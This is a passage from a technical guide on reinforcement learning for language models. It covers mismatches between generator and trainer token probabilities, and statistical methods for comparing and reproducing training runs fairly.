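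Some of the mismatch comes from top-p sampling rather than rounding. Top-p sampling keeps only the most likely tokens, up to a total probability of p, and rescales their probabilities to add up to 1. With p = 0.95, a token that the model gives a probability of 0.57 may have a 0.60 chance of being sampled. Yao and colleagues found that vLLM's newer engine could not directly return these adjusted probabilities, and patched it to do so. *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also recommends reporting the distribution that the engine actually sampled from.

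This mismatch can distort the KL penalty in RLHF. If the code takes the policy's probabilities from the generator, after top-p rescaling, and the reference model's from the trainer, without rescaling, the gap can reach 0.051 nats per token, or about 26 nats over 500 tokens. At a β of 0.05, that adds a penalty of 1.3 points before the policy has changed. Sampling without top-p is the safest setting for training.

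### How small gaps add up

A response's probability is the product of its token probabilities, so small differences in those probabilities compound. The table shows two invented cases. In the first, the trainer gives every token a probability 0.1 percent lower than the generator does. In the second, the gaps are random, with a standard deviation of 1 percent, and partly cancel.

| Response length in tokens | Trainer's probability ÷ generator's, constant gap | Typical factor between the two, random gaps |
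|---|---|---|
| 53 | 0.95 | 1.08 |
| 500 | 0.61 | 1.25 |
| 8,000 | 0.0003 | 2.45 |

The summaries of Huang and colleagues would hardly suffer, while a long chain of reasoning could.

Real gaps vary more from token to token than this. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) traces one sentence from an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. The two programs agreed closely on most tokens, but at one position the most likely token was "that" in the generator and a colon and a line break in the trainer. In a training run with a smaller model, the average gap per batch was small, but the largest gaps were close to 1 in log-probability, a factor of about 2.7 in probability. Yao and colleagues found tokens with a probability of 1 in vLLM and 0 in FSDP.

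The policy gradient estimates an average over the current policy's responses. If the generator produces a response 2.45 times as often as the trainer's probabilities imply, that response counts 2.45 times as much as it should. Even rollouts generated with the latest weights are then off-policy, meaning they come from a different distribution than the one the trainer computes.

### Where the gap enters the loss

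The probability ratio requires the token's probability at generation, which code can get in two ways. With recomputation, the trainer calculates it by processing the finished response again before the first update. With bypass, the trainer uses the probability that the generator returned.

Suppose the generator gave a token a probability of 0.50, the trainer gave it 0.40 with the same weights, and after an update the trainer gives it 0.44. Recomputation yields a ratio of 0.44/0.40 = 1.10, and bypass yields 0.44/0.50 = 0.88. The two are related by

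0.44/0.50 = (0.44/0.40) × (0.40/0.50)

*Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls the first factor on the right the update ratio and the second the mismatch ratio, and only the update ratio measures learning.

Recomputation keeps the mismatch out of the clipping decision, but nothing in the loss then corrects for it. The logged KL between the old and new policy doesn't reflect the mismatch either, because the trainer computes both sets of probabilities. With bypass, the mismatch shows up in the ratio, but clipping treats it as a policy change. In the example, the update made the token more likely, yet the ratio is below 1, as if the token had become less likely.

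### Evidence from training runs

The clearest test changes only the generation engine. "Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch" introduces VeXact, an engine whose token probabilities match those of FSDP bit for bit. The paper's first experiments trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 mixture-of-experts model on math problems with REINFORCE, a policy-gradient method that takes one step per batch and doesn't clip. With vLLM, training reward reached 0.574 and then fell to 0.255 after step 280, and the score on AIME 2024 problems fell from 0.293 to 0.067. With VeXact, training reward kept rising to 0.753 and the AIME score to 0.534.

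GRPO with a 1.7-billion-parameter model gave a similar result. Training reward stayed near 0.93 with VeXact. With vLLM and recomputation, it fell from 0.87 to about 0.40 in 650 steps, partly recovered, then dropped to almost zero after about step 1,665. With bypass, it fell to about 0.4 and stayed there. Runs with two other seeds and with a Llama model supported the same conclusion. During the first 700 steps with recomputation, the KL divergence between the old and new policy stayed close to that of the VeXact run, even as the reward fell.

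Hugging Face's *Defeating the trainer-generator precision mismatch in TRL* (2026) explains one way bypass fails. In its test, the reward was the negative length of the response, so a 0.6-billion-parameter model only had to learn to stop immediately. With a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, the model failed to learn this in 100 steps when training ran in 32-bit precision and generation in bf16, but it succeeded when both used the same precision.

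Clipping caused the failure. At step 3, when the policy had barely changed, 13.5 percent of tokens were outside the clip range, compared with 1.0 percent in a run with matched precision. Rounding alone had pushed most of these tokens past the limit, and many of them lost their gradient. Hugging Face calls this phantom clipping. Widening ε to 10 made the failing run succeed even though the rounding gap remained, which is good evidence that clipping was the cause. It isn't a good general fix, because it also removes the limit on real policy changes. A learning rate of 10⁻⁵ also worked, but that rate may be unsafe with a learned reward.

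Large models can fail much faster. vLLM cites a report by Fireworks, which sells inference and training services, about a run with GLM-5.2. The KL divergence between trainer and generator was about 0.013, yet clipping discarded roughly 45 percent of the tokens, and the reward collapsed around step 20. A run with bitwise-matched probabilities clipped no tokens and remained stable.

The mismatch doesn't always matter. Yao and colleagues found that it may be negligible when training a 32-billion-parameter model with PPO on grade-school math, although it destabilized a model of the same size on harder problems. The rewards in all these experiments came from automatic checks. The bias doesn't depend on the source of the reward, so it should also occur in RLHF, but typical chat answers are much shorter than the 8,192 or 20,480 tokens allowed in the VeXact runs. In RLHF, whether the training reward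 rises or falls can help identify the cause of a collapse. The reward fell or stalled in these runs, whereas it usually rises when a policy exploits its reward model.

### Correcting the loss

Importance sampling multiplies each token's loss by the mismatch ratio. In the example above, the generator samples the token too often from the trainer's point of view, so the token gets a weight of 0.8. The trouble comes from rare tokens. If the generator gave a token 0.01 and the trainer gives it 0.20, its weight is 20, and a few such tokens can dominate a batch. Truncated importance sampling, the correction that Yao and colleagues proposed, caps the weight:

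weight = min( trainer's probability ÷ generator's probability, C )

The cap makes the correction slightly biased but keeps it stable. When Yao and colleagues compared alternatives on grade-school math with a 0.5-billion-parameter model, only the truncated version worked consistently. Uncapped weights amplified the noise in the gradient. In a 1.5-billion-parameter run with small gaps between generation and training probabilities, truncation brought no clear benefit but did no harm. Truncation also makes faster, less precise generation usable. Their 32-billion-parameter run with 8-bit generation and truncation matched the bf16 run with truncation and beat the bf16 run without it.

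Truncation needs the trainer's probabilities from before the update. Code that already recomputes them for the clipped ratio can apply the correction with almost no extra computation. Other code needs an extra forward pass, which *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* (Qi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) estimates at about 25 percent of the training computation.

Another objection, a theoretical one, is that a token's weight corrects for the probability of that token but not of the text before it. Suppose the generator picks an opening word twice as often as the trainer would. That word gets a weight of 0.5, but the weights of later tokens aren't halved, even though the trainer would have reached that point half as often.

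Masking can apply to the whole response. The version that Qi and colleagues tested comes from *When Speed Kills Stability* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025). It multiplies the mismatch ratios of all tokens, weights the response by the product, and drops the response if the product exceeds C. This accounts for the text before each token, but the product varies greatly between long responses. With the random gaps in the table, the product is often close to a limit of 3 for an 8,000-token response but far below it for a 53-token one. In RLHF, such a filter would remove long answers more often than short ones and could teach the policy to write shorter answers. verl 0.6.0 added a variant that uses the geometric mean of the token ratios, which removes most of this dependence on length.

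Qi and colleagues compared these corrections on 1,460 math problems, chosen so that a 1.5-billion-parameter model initially solved each one between 20 and 80 percent of the time. With a sound training method, the model should eventually solve nearly all of them.

| Method | Best training accuracy | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO, bf16 | 73% in verl, 84% in Oat | Collapsed early |
| GRPO with token truncation, bf16 | 82% in verl, 88% in Oat | Collapsed later |
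| GRPO with response masking, bf16 | 95% | Stable but slow |
| FP16 for generation and training | 99% | Stable and faster |

(Oat is another training library.) Repeating the comparison in two libraries makes a bug in one of them an unlikely explanation.

Corrections worked better in the VeXact experiments, which reused this problem set. Truncating token weights and rejecting whole responses with a large total mismatch gave results close to those of the matched run. Rejection worked better with the mismatch ratio alone than with a ratio that also included the policy's own change. But most users would have to choose the truncation and rejection thresholds without a matched run to compare with, which the researchers had.

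*Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch* also describes score centering, which needs no ratios. Suppose the generator gives "yes" a probability of 0.82 and the trainer gives it 0.80. If every answer had an advantage of 1, the updates should average zero, but they average 0.82 × 0.2 − 0.18 × 0.8 = 0.02. Score centering subtracts this average, which would otherwise push the trainer towards "yes" regardless of the answer's quality.

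Training improves the model as the trainer computes it, but the deployed model runs on an inference engine. Correcting the loss does not remove this mismatch, which Qi and colleagues call the deployment gap and blame for part of the difference between 95 and 99 percent. Final evaluations should therefore use the engine and number format that will serve the model.

### Removing the difference at its source

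Higher precision is the simplest way to shrink the gap. FP16 and bf16 both use 16 bits, but FP16 uses three more for precision, so its numbers are eight times more closely spaced. Qi and colleagues found that the mismatch for whole responses was about 24 times smaller with FP16. Precision alone didn't make the starting model better at math, so the gains probably came from the closer match. FP16 also helped in runs with LoRA, with a 14-billion-parameter model and with a mixture-of-experts model.

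The drawback of FP16 is its narrow range. Values above about 65,500 overflow, and gradients below about 0.00006 lose precision or become zero. Loss scaling protects small gradients by multiplying the loss by a large number before the backward pass and dividing the gradients by the same number afterwards. Common frameworks support it, but Qi and colleagues warn that very large models may still overflow. Overflows would be visible in a log of the scaling factor, because the software lowers the factor after each one.

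Raising the precision on only one side gives mixed results. When Qi and colleagues trained in bf16 and generated in 32-bit precision, training was stable, but generation took nearly three times as long. If generation normally takes 70 percent of a run's time, the whole run would take about 2.4 times as long. Hugging Face's failing run used the higher precision in the trainer instead. The old probabilities may explain the different outcomes. Qi and colleagues' GRPO recomputed them, while Hugging Face's trainer took them from vLLM, so rounding affected its clipping.

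For most users, Hugging Face recommends bf16 arithmetic in both programs, with a 32-bit copy of the weights for the optimizer. It prefers fp16 in both where hardware and software allow it. The 32-bit copy matters because a run that stored the weights only in bf16 failed at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, even though both programs used the same arithmetic. It probably failed because of the lost weight updates described in the section on learning rates.

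*FP8-RL* (2026) describes routing replay, in which the generator records which experts it used for each token and the trainer then uses the same ones. A model with 48 expert layers and eight experts per token makes 384 choices per token, or about 3 million for an 8,000-token response, and the software has to store and transfer them all. Replay does not remove the other rounding differences. After several optimizer steps, it may also force the trainer to use experts that the updated router would no longer choose. Pan found routing replay in five of his seven frameworks, and truncation and masking in six.

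Batch-invariant kernels make generation repeatable by fixing the order of addition regardless of batch size, but they can't remove the mismatch with training unless the trainer's kernels match too. vLLM's *No More Train-Inference Mismatch* matched them by checking every kernel call in the forward pass, importing vLLM's operations into the TorchTitan trainer, and writing backward passes for them. The kernels are slower because they can't adapt to the batch, and a new model type may need more of this work. Exact matching is therefore most useful for diagnosis. If a short matched run trains normally where the ordinary one fails, the mismatch is the cause.

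### Stale and interrupted rollouts

Asynchronous training adds a second gap, because its rollouts come from older weights. *Partial Rollout vs Consistent Rollout in LLM RL* describes how some systems interrupt unfinished responses when new weights arrive and then continue them, so the beginning and end of one response can come from different policies. No single set of weights can reproduce all the token probabilities in such a response, so the generator has to save each token's probability when it samples the token.

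verl treats stale weights and software differences as one problem. It distinguishes the policy that generated the data, the policy from which the clip range measures change, and the policy being trained. This is convenient, but the two gaps call for different remedies. The VeXact paper cites work in which methods that handle stale data well, such as PPO's clipping, failed against numerical differences. Staleness also shrinks when the generator gets new weights more often, while rounding differences remain.

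Separating the two gaps may also explain why a logged mismatch can grow. Qi and colleagues saw the mismatch rise before every collapse and suggest using it as an early warning. *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* finds that the part due to the engines' arithmetic stays roughly constant, while another part varies with the trainer. A rising total may therefore reflect changes in the policy rather than an increase in the arithmetic part.

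### Different tokens and missing responses

Comparing the probabilities is meaningful only if generation and training use the same tokens. Suppose the policy samples "un" and "happy" as two tokens, and the code converts the response to text and tokenizes it again for training. The tokenizer may then produce the single token "unhappy", and the trainer computes a probability for a token that the policy never sampled. *Rollout Cards* (Masters, Liu and Albrecht, 2026) cites a public verl issue about diverging tokenization that several users reproduced independently. Passing the sampled token IDs straight to the trainer avoids the problem. A reward model with a different tokenizer still needs text, but that text should never replace the stored IDs.

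Missing responses are harder to notice. Masters and colleagues audited how 50 training and evaluation projects handle failures, and 31 of the audit's 51 entries dropped failures without a visible counter. When a reward function crashes, the Verifiers library records a reward of zero, while TRL's GRPO trainer marks a missing reward as undefined. If an engine starts returning empty text, a run that converts errors to zeros could keep training and appear to have a bad policy. Counting empty, failed and skipped responses in every batch prevents that confusion.

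### A test procedure

Before training, the following checks take little time compared with a failed run:

1. Generate a few hundred responses with the real length limit, sampling settings and batch size. Confirm that the trainer receives exactly the sampled token IDs and that none of the responses is unexpectedly empty.
2. Compute the trainer's log-probabilities for these responses with the same weights. Record the average gap with its sign, the average size and the largest gap. Gaps on nearly every token suggest a wrong temperature or a top-p problem, while a few large ones suggest rounding or expert selection.
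3. Score some responses alone and then in a full batch, using the same program. Any difference shows how much the batch affects the result.
4. Take one optimizer step with a deliberately high learning rate, send the weights to the generator, repeat the comparison and discard the model. A large gap means that the generator still has the old weights. At a normal learning rate this error would be easy to miss, since fewer than 1 percent of the weights changed in vLLM's bf16 copy after the first step of Hugging Face's test.

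With bypass, the zero-learning-rate check from the previous section also exposes mismatches. verl-omni's *Common Pitfalls*, a guide to training image and video generators, describes a bug this check reveals, in which the code rounded stored samples to bf16. As a result, the average ratio was 0.99996 instead of 1, and KL and clipping were raised before the weights had changed.

During training, the log should include the average and largest gap, the share of truncated tokens and masked responses, the number of empty or failed responses, and the age of the rollouts in optimizer steps. The *training inference mismatch* page in the documentation for Swift, another fine-tuning library, adds the effective sample size, which is the squared mean of the weights divided by the mean of their squares. It is 1 when all weights are equal. Four responses with weights of 1, 1, 1 and 5 give 0.57, so they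 provide only about as much information as two equally weighted responses. Swift can log these quantities without changing the loss if `--log_rollout_offpolicy_metrics true` is set.

Different token IDs, old weights in the generator or a batch of empty responses should stop a run immediately, since more training can't fix any of them. There is no agreed limit for numerical gaps. With bypass, a clip fraction of several percent on the first optimizer step justifies a pause, using Hugging Face's 1.0 and 13.5 percent as a rough guide. With recomputation, that fraction stays near zero, so only a direct comparison of the generation and training probabilities is informative. If the gap keeps growing for dozens of steps while the reward stalls or falls, the best response is to save a checkpoint, match the number formats, and continue from a checkpoint made before the gap began to grow.

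## Comparing runs and methods fairly

Two runs with the same settings and no bugs still end with different scores. A new method's lead means little unless it is larger than the usual gap between such runs and the older method was tuned about as much.

Three sources of variation affect a reported score. Evaluation sampling covers both the choice of test questions and the answers the model happens to generate. The training seed sets the order of the prompts and the random draws behind every rollout. Checkpoint choice matters because scores rise and fall during a run. Adding test questions mainly reduces the variation from evaluation sampling, so the other two sources each need their own remedy.

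### Noise from the evaluation

If a model has a probability p of answering each of n questions correctly, the standard error of its score is

√( p(1 − p) / n )

AIME 2024 has 30 questions, so each answer is worth 3.3 points. If a model has a 50% chance of answering each question correctly, its score has a standard error of 9.1 points. The difference between two such models has a standard error of 12.9 points, so even a 20-point lead could be luck.

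Averaging several answers per question helps, but less than it seems. Suppose a model has an 80 percent chance of solving each of 15 questions and a 20 percent chance of solving each of the other 15.

| Answers per question | Standard error on these 30 questions | Standard error for new questions of this kind |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.3 points | 9.1 points |
| 32 | 1.3 points | 5.6 points |

With 32 answers per question, the score on these 30 questions is precise. But another 30 might include more easy ones, and only a larger set reduces the uncertainty that comes from the choice of questions.

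In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) evaluated the same models repeatedly, changing only the sampling seed, and found that scores on small math tests had standard deviations of 5 to 15 points. When they evaluated published models under one protocol, the gains from reinforcement learning were much smaller than originally reported.

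Other tasks have the same problem. In *Data Recipes for Agentic Models*, Raoof, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) trained models to carry out software tasks in the OpenThoughts-Agent project. When they evaluated one checkpoint twice, its scores differed by 0.3 to 3.7 points on most benchmarks but by about 11 points on one with only 50 tasks. Verma's *What Broke & Why* mentions a ranking based on 36 samples that changed when the evaluation used 500. For scores near 50 percent, the standard error is 8.3 points with 36 samples and 2.2 with 500.

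Comparing two models question by question removes some of the noise, because both face the same easy and hard questions. Suppose model A answers 400 of 500 questions correctly and model B answers 390. If the two scores were independent, A's 2-point lead would have a standard error of 2.6 points. But if the models differ on only 50 questions, with A alone right on 30 and B alone right on 20, the standard error is √50 / 500, or 1.4 points. The lead is still unconvincing, but the test is almost twice as sensitive without any additional questions.

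Some results are much clearer. Raoof and colleagues tested a model on 100 software tasks before and after reinforcement learning. The trained model passed 18 tasks that the earlier checkpoint had failed, and failed one that it had passed. If the two checkpoints were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur about once in 13,000 comparisons. Evaluation luck is therefore very unlikely to explain the improvement, although this test can't show whether a second training run would do as well.

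### Noise from the training seed

A policy generates its own training data, so a small early difference between two runs can grow. Fixing the seed doesn't fully prevent this, because numerical differences during generation can still change a sampled token.

Few RLHF papers repeat a run, but Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) repeated one of their configurations in *Where and What to Reward?*. They used PPO in verl to train Qwen3-4B-Base on 5,000 prompts, half math problems and half chat requests, and scored all responses with a learned reward model. The table shows their results for two seeds.

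| Benchmark | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|
| MATH500 (math) | 80.6 | 78.6 |
| AIME, mean of three years | 14.4 | 12.9 |
| GPQA-Diamond (198 science questions) | 45.0 | 49.0 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 79.3 | 81.1 |
| AlpacaEval 2 (chat, graded by a model) | 52.5 | 54.0 |
| Arena-Hard (chat, graded by a model) | 77.0 | 76.6 |

The rest of the paper compares eight combinations of prompts and rewards, with one run each in the main table. MATH500 scores range from 77.6 to 81.0, and runs that differ only in seed are 2 points apart, so the ranking means little. AlpacaEval scores range from 29.9 to 61.2, much more than the difference between seeds. The experiment therefore supports the main claim, that conversation improves much more with a reward model and chat prompts than with verifiable rewards. A smaller claim, that a verifier helps more on the hardest math problems, rests on AIME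 scores of 14.3 and 11.7, a difference less than twice that between seeds.

Two seeds are also too few to estimate the noise well. If scores are normally distributed, the true standard deviation could plausibly be anywhere from half to 32 times the value estimated from two runs. Repeating only one configuration doesn't show whether the others are equally stable.

Raoof and colleagues compared three near-replicates of an 8-billion-parameter agent. Average scores differed by 1.6 points on the main benchmarks and by 2.0 points on benchmarks the team had held back during development. Scores on individual benchmarks varied more. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, which has 89 tasks, the three runs scored 13.5, 8.6 and 12.4. This spread is only a rough guide to seed noise, because the runs used different checkpoints and one supposedly had a different learning rate. The paper's settings list gives the same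 rate, 5 × 10⁻⁶, for the main run, so the actual difference is unclear.

The same team trained one agent on each of eight data sources, and the average scores ranged from 14.1 to 21.7. The best source led the second by 4.3 points, about twice the spread between near-replicates, which is a rough guide to how much scores vary between runs. The bottom six were within 2.1 points of one another, so their order could easily change if the runs were repeated.

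The number of seeds needed depends on the size of the difference between methods. The next table shows how large the gap between two methods' average scores must be to reach significance at the usual 5 percent level, if the scores of repeated runs have a standard deviation of 1 point. That is close to what both teams found for averages or individual chat benchmarks.

| Seeds per method | Total runs | Smallest significant gap |
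|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 4.3 points |
| 3 | 6 | 2.3 points |
| 5 | 10 | 1.5 points |
| 10 | 20 | 0.9 points |

An experiment would still miss a true difference of exactly this size about half the time. Going from two seeds to three brings the largest improvement, partly because two runs give a poor estimate of the noise.

The standard deviation can change with the method. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained Qwen3 8B to write short programs while deliberately corrupting some of the rewards. The standard deviation of the runs' best scores was 1.0 points with correct rewards, 3.5 points at a corruption rate of 40 percent and 11.3 points at 50 percent. Methods with more variable results therefore need more seeds.

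Averages also hide collapsed runs. If a recipe fails in a quarter of its runs, there is a 42 percent chance that none of three seeds will fail. A report should therefore list every run, including the failed ones.

Reinforcement-learning researchers discussed how to compare runs fairly before RLHF became common. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2018), Henderson, Islam and colleagues ran one algorithm ten times on a simulated running task, changing only the random seed. When they split the runs into two groups of five, the groups' average learning curves differed enough to look as if they came from two different algorithms.

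### Reporting the best checkpoint

Suppose a policy has stopped improving and each evaluation has random noise with a standard deviation of 2 points. The highest of ten independent evaluations will on average be 3.1 points above the true score, and the highest of 20 will be 3.7 points above. Neighboring checkpoints resemble each other, so the inflation is usually smaller in practice, but a run with more evaluations still has more chances of a lucky score.

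Some of the difference between the best and last checkpoints is real, because policies can get worse with further training. The table shows Plesner and colleagues' scores for both checkpoints, on a scale from 0 to 1. In the corrupted runs, the code inverted all test results for a prompt 10 percent of the time.

| Model and reward | Seeds | Best checkpoint | Last checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM4 9B, correct | 3 | 0.905 | 0.884 |
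| GLM4 9B, 10% corrupted | 3 | 0.900 | 0.895 |
| Qwen3 8B, correct | 4 | 0.900 | 0.884 |
| Qwen3 8B, 10% corrupted | 6 | 0.891 | 0.883 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, correct | 2 | 0.658 | 0.505 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 10% corrupted | 1 | 0.651 | 0.542 |

For GLM4 and Llama, training with correct rewards scores higher than training with corrupted rewards at the best checkpoint, but lower at the last. Llama's 15-point drop is far too large to be evaluation noise. Its best checkpoint came early, at around step 59, so reporting only the best score would hide the later decline.

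The best scores of the Qwen runs weren't strictly comparable either. Most of the later corrupted runs were evaluated every 10 steps and the clean ones every 20, and some runs lasted longer. Plesner and colleagues therefore reanalyzed all 37 Qwen runs by averaging the scores at steps 239 and 259, regardless of which checkpoint was best. By this measure, corruption rates up to 20 percent lowered scores by less than 1 point on average.

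Small average losses don't prove that corruption is harmless. At a 20 percent corruption rate, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8, so a loss of nearly 3 points remains plausible. The interval covers only variation between seeds on the same 90 test problems, and a new set of problems would add uncertainty.

The choice of checkpoint can reverse a ranking, as Yin and colleagues' results by epoch show. After five epochs, a policy trained on web questions with an answer-checking model scored 53.5 on GPQA-Diamond, ahead of the 48.0 scored by a policy trained on chat prompts with a reward model. After 15 epochs, the first policy had fallen to 38.9, while the second scored 49.0.

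The safest rule is to decide before training which checkpoints will count, for example by averaging the last two evaluations. Researchers can also choose the best checkpoint afterward if they select it on one set of prompts and report its score on a separate set. In that case, both methods being compared need the same number of checkpoints. The same caution applies to picking the best prompt format or evaluation software for each model.

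### Unequal tuning

Repeating runs carefully does not make a comparison fair if the baseline was left untuned. If a researcher tries eight equally good settings for a new method, and scores vary between seeds with a standard deviation of 1 point, the highest of the eight scores will on average be 1.4 points above the settings' true level. If one setting really is better, the new method's advantage grows further. A baseline left at its default settings gets neither benefit.

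Sampling settings can have a large effect on scores. When Plesner and colleagues lowered the training temperature for Qwen3 8B from 1.0 to 0.7, the best score with correct rewards fell from 0.900 to 0.803, although only one run used the lower temperature. Lowering top-p from 1.00 to 0.95 reduced GLM4's best score from 0.905 to 0.817 in two runs. These drops of about 9 points are much larger than the effect of corrupting one reward in five.

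A comparison of PPO and GRPO at TRL's defaults tests the defaults as much as the algorithms, because the two trainers use different temperatures, learning rates, numbers of update epochs and KL coefficients (β). Identical settings aren't automatically fair either, since a learning rate or β that suits one method may not suit another.

*Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) found that most of PPO's gain in reward over its predecessor, TRPO (trust region policy optimization), came from details of the code, such as reward scaling and a falling learning rate, rather than from the clipped objective.

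### PPO against DPO

The dispute between PPO and DPO is largely about tuning. DPO has only a few settings, so an ordinary attempt may come close to its best result, whereas PPO can fail in many ways. By 2024, DPO and similar methods often led academic benchmarks, although some of the best-known commercial assistants used PPO.

In *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) identified three choices that mattered for PPO: normalizing the advantages, using large batches, and updating the reference model as a moving average of the policy. With these choices, PPO outperformed DPO in all their dialogue and programming tests. The programming results are less relevant to RLHF because unit tests supplied the reward.

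DPO also improved when the researchers first fine-tuned the starting model on the preference data, which brought the model's responses closer to those in the comparisons. Collecting new comparisons of the current policy's responses helped too. The study therefore shows that a weak setup can worsen either method's results.

*Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2024) compared the two methods using the same starting model and preference data, and varied the components of training separately. PPO beat DPO by up to 2.5 points in math and 1.2 points in general domains. Better preference data had a larger effect, improving instruction following and truthfulness by up to 8 points. Larger reward models improved math by up to 5 points but made little difference elsewhere.

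An advantage of 1 or 2 points is about as large as the differences between seeds that Yin and colleagues measured, so agreement across several datasets is more persuasive than any single comparison. Lambert's more recent judgment that DPO is slightly behind fits both studies, but he co-authored the second, so his judgment isn't independent of them.

The evidence suggests that well-tuned PPO has a small advantage, but it doesn't show that PPO is the better choice for a given amount of computing time. In the time one PPO run takes, a team could run DPO several times and choose the best learning rate and value of β. A comparison should therefore state whether it holds data, computing time or the number of tuning runs equal.

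### Judges that favor length

Model judges tend to prefer longer answers, and RLHF often makes answers longer, so a method can win through length alone. AlpacaEval 2 offers a length-controlled win rate to correct for this. It fits a regression to the judge's decisions and estimates how often the model would win if its answers were as long as the reference answers.

The table shows four runs by Yin and colleagues that used the same reward model but different prompts.

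| Training prompts | Median answer, in tokens | Raw win rate | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Math | 400 | 33.2 | 34.3 |
| Web questions | 528 | 53.4 | 47.8 |
| Half math, half chat | 665 | 68.1 | 54.0 |
| Chat | 729 | 68.8 | 61.2 |

The last two runs are nearly tied on raw win rate but differ by 7.2 points after the length correction. The half-chat run's lead over the math run shrinks from 34.9 points to 19.7, so length accounts for only part of the apparent improvement.

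The correction can take fewer points from a run with longer answers. The chat run's answers are longer than the half-chat run's, but it loses only 7.6 points, while the half-chat run loses 14.1. The regression estimates how each model's wins depend on length, so it can be wrong if the longer answers are also more useful. Raw and corrected win rates are worth reporting together with answer lengths. A simple additional check is to compare win rates only on prompts where the two models' answers are similar in length.

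Formatting can also sway a judge. Arena-Hard's style control adjusts for length and markdown features such as headings and lists. With this control, the chat run's win rate fell from 79.4 to 77.0, while a run on math problems with verifiable rewards scored 62.8. Style therefore explains little of the gap between the two runs.

Changing the judge had a much larger effect on the numbers. On AlpacaEval, the chat run's length-controlled win rate was 61.2 with Qwen2-72B-Instruct as judge and 21.9 with Gemini 3.8 Flash. The math run with verifiable rewards scored 29.9 and 8.9 with the same two judges. The chat run scored higher with both judges, but win rates from different judges aren't directly comparable. A second judge is especially useful when the first may favor the same kinds of responses as the reward model, because the policy has been trained to produce those responses.

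### Base models that improve anyway

A large gain over the base model doesn't prove that the model learned anything from the reward. In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), Shao, Li and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with rewards assigned at random, and its accuracy on MATH500 rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points when they rewarded correct answers. Rewarding incorrect answers also helped. Random rewards and rewards for incorrect answers generally failed to improve Llama and OLMo models.

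The likely explanation is that training brought out behavior the Qwen model had already learned, such as reasoning in computer code. Shao and colleagues suggest that when rewards were random, clipping caused this, because it can favor tokens that are already likely even when the advantages average zero. This model may therefore learn almost nothing from a new reward even if its score rises by 22 points.

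Random rewards were still 7.7 points worse than correct ones, so the result doesn't mean reward quality is unimportant. Plesner and colleagues also cite a 2026 rebuttal by Zhu and Kang, who argue that noisy rewards do hurt performance.

Apparently meaningless rewards can also contain a hidden signal. When Plesner and colleagues invert every test result for a prompt, each advantage A becomes −A, provided that all the responses contain code. If this happens with probability p, the average advantage is

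(1 − p)·A + p·(−A) = (1 − 2p)·A

At p = 0.1, 80 percent of the signal remains. At p = 0.5, none remains, but the average best score of Qwen3 8B still rose from 0.487 before training to 0.599. One reason may be that the code never inverted the 0.25 penalty for leaving out a code block. The policy could therefore still learn to finish its answers in the right format, whereas early responses often ran out of tokens first.

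The scoring code can also make the base model's score too low. Some of Qwen3-8B-Base's programs contained the characters for a line break instead of an actual line break. When Yin and colleagues repaired these programs automatically, the base model's score on MBPP, a set of basic Python problems, rose from 9.8 to 43.1. The repair added at most 0.8 points to the scores of runs trained with verifiable rewards. One of those runs scored 66.9 with the repair, about 24 points more than the base model. Without the repair, the gain would have been about 56 points.

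Two controls would help with these problems. One is to shuffle the rewards among the responses to each prompt, which keeps the spread of the scores but removes their connection to quality, including any hidden reward for format. The other is to repeat the experiment with another model family. Yin and colleagues repeated part of theirs with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, and the math gains were much smaller than with Qwen. Training on chat prompts with a reward model still did better on AlpacaEval, scoring 35.1 compared with about 23 for verifiable rewards. Their finding about conversation is therefore less likely to depend on Qwen than the large gains in math are.

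### A minimum design for a small budget

Twelve runs are enough for a basic comparison of two RLHF methods:

1. Before training, write down the main measure, the checkpoint rule and the smallest difference that would matter in practice. Use the same starting model, data, reward model and software versions for both methods.
2. Spend three runs per method on tuning, for example at three learning rates. Run them at full length if possible, because a high rate can win a short test and exploit the reward model later.
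3. Train the best setting of each method again with three new seeds. Leave the tuning runs out of the final averages, since their scores helped decide which setting won.
4. Evaluate on at least 500 prompts that played no part in tuning. Let a judge that is independent of the reward model compare the two methods' responses directly, and show it each pair in both orders.
5. Report every run, the average gap with its uncertainty, the length of the answers and the KL from the reference model. If the methods end at very different KL values, also compare checkpoints with similar KL.
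6. Read some responses from every run, because similar scores can hide different behavior. Hu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *PRIOR*, trained three versions of a model that could use tools. All three had final accuracies between 66 and 68 percent, but they used tools on 75, 21 and 5 percent of the questions.

If repeated runs vary by about 1 point, three seeds per method can establish a gap of roughly 2.3 points or more. A smaller gap is inconclusive, so it is reasonable to choose the method that is simpler or uses less compute. A run with shuffled rewards is worth adding when the claim is about the reward itself.

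If the budget allows only two full runs, each method gets one seed and no tuning, so the experiment can compare the two resulting checkpoints but not the methods themselves. It can still serve as a screening test. Assuming the same 1-point variation between seeds, a gap below about 2.8 points could be seed noise alone, while a larger gap justifies repeating both runs.

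## Reproducing a reported training run

If a reproduction scores 4 points below the published result, the cause could be missing data, a different prompt template, a different optimizer formula or an unlucky seed, and the score alone isn't enough to identify which. A matching score isn't conclusive either, because two errors can cancel. It is therefore better to check the steps of a run in the order the code executes them, and to compare the final scores last.

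### The order of checks

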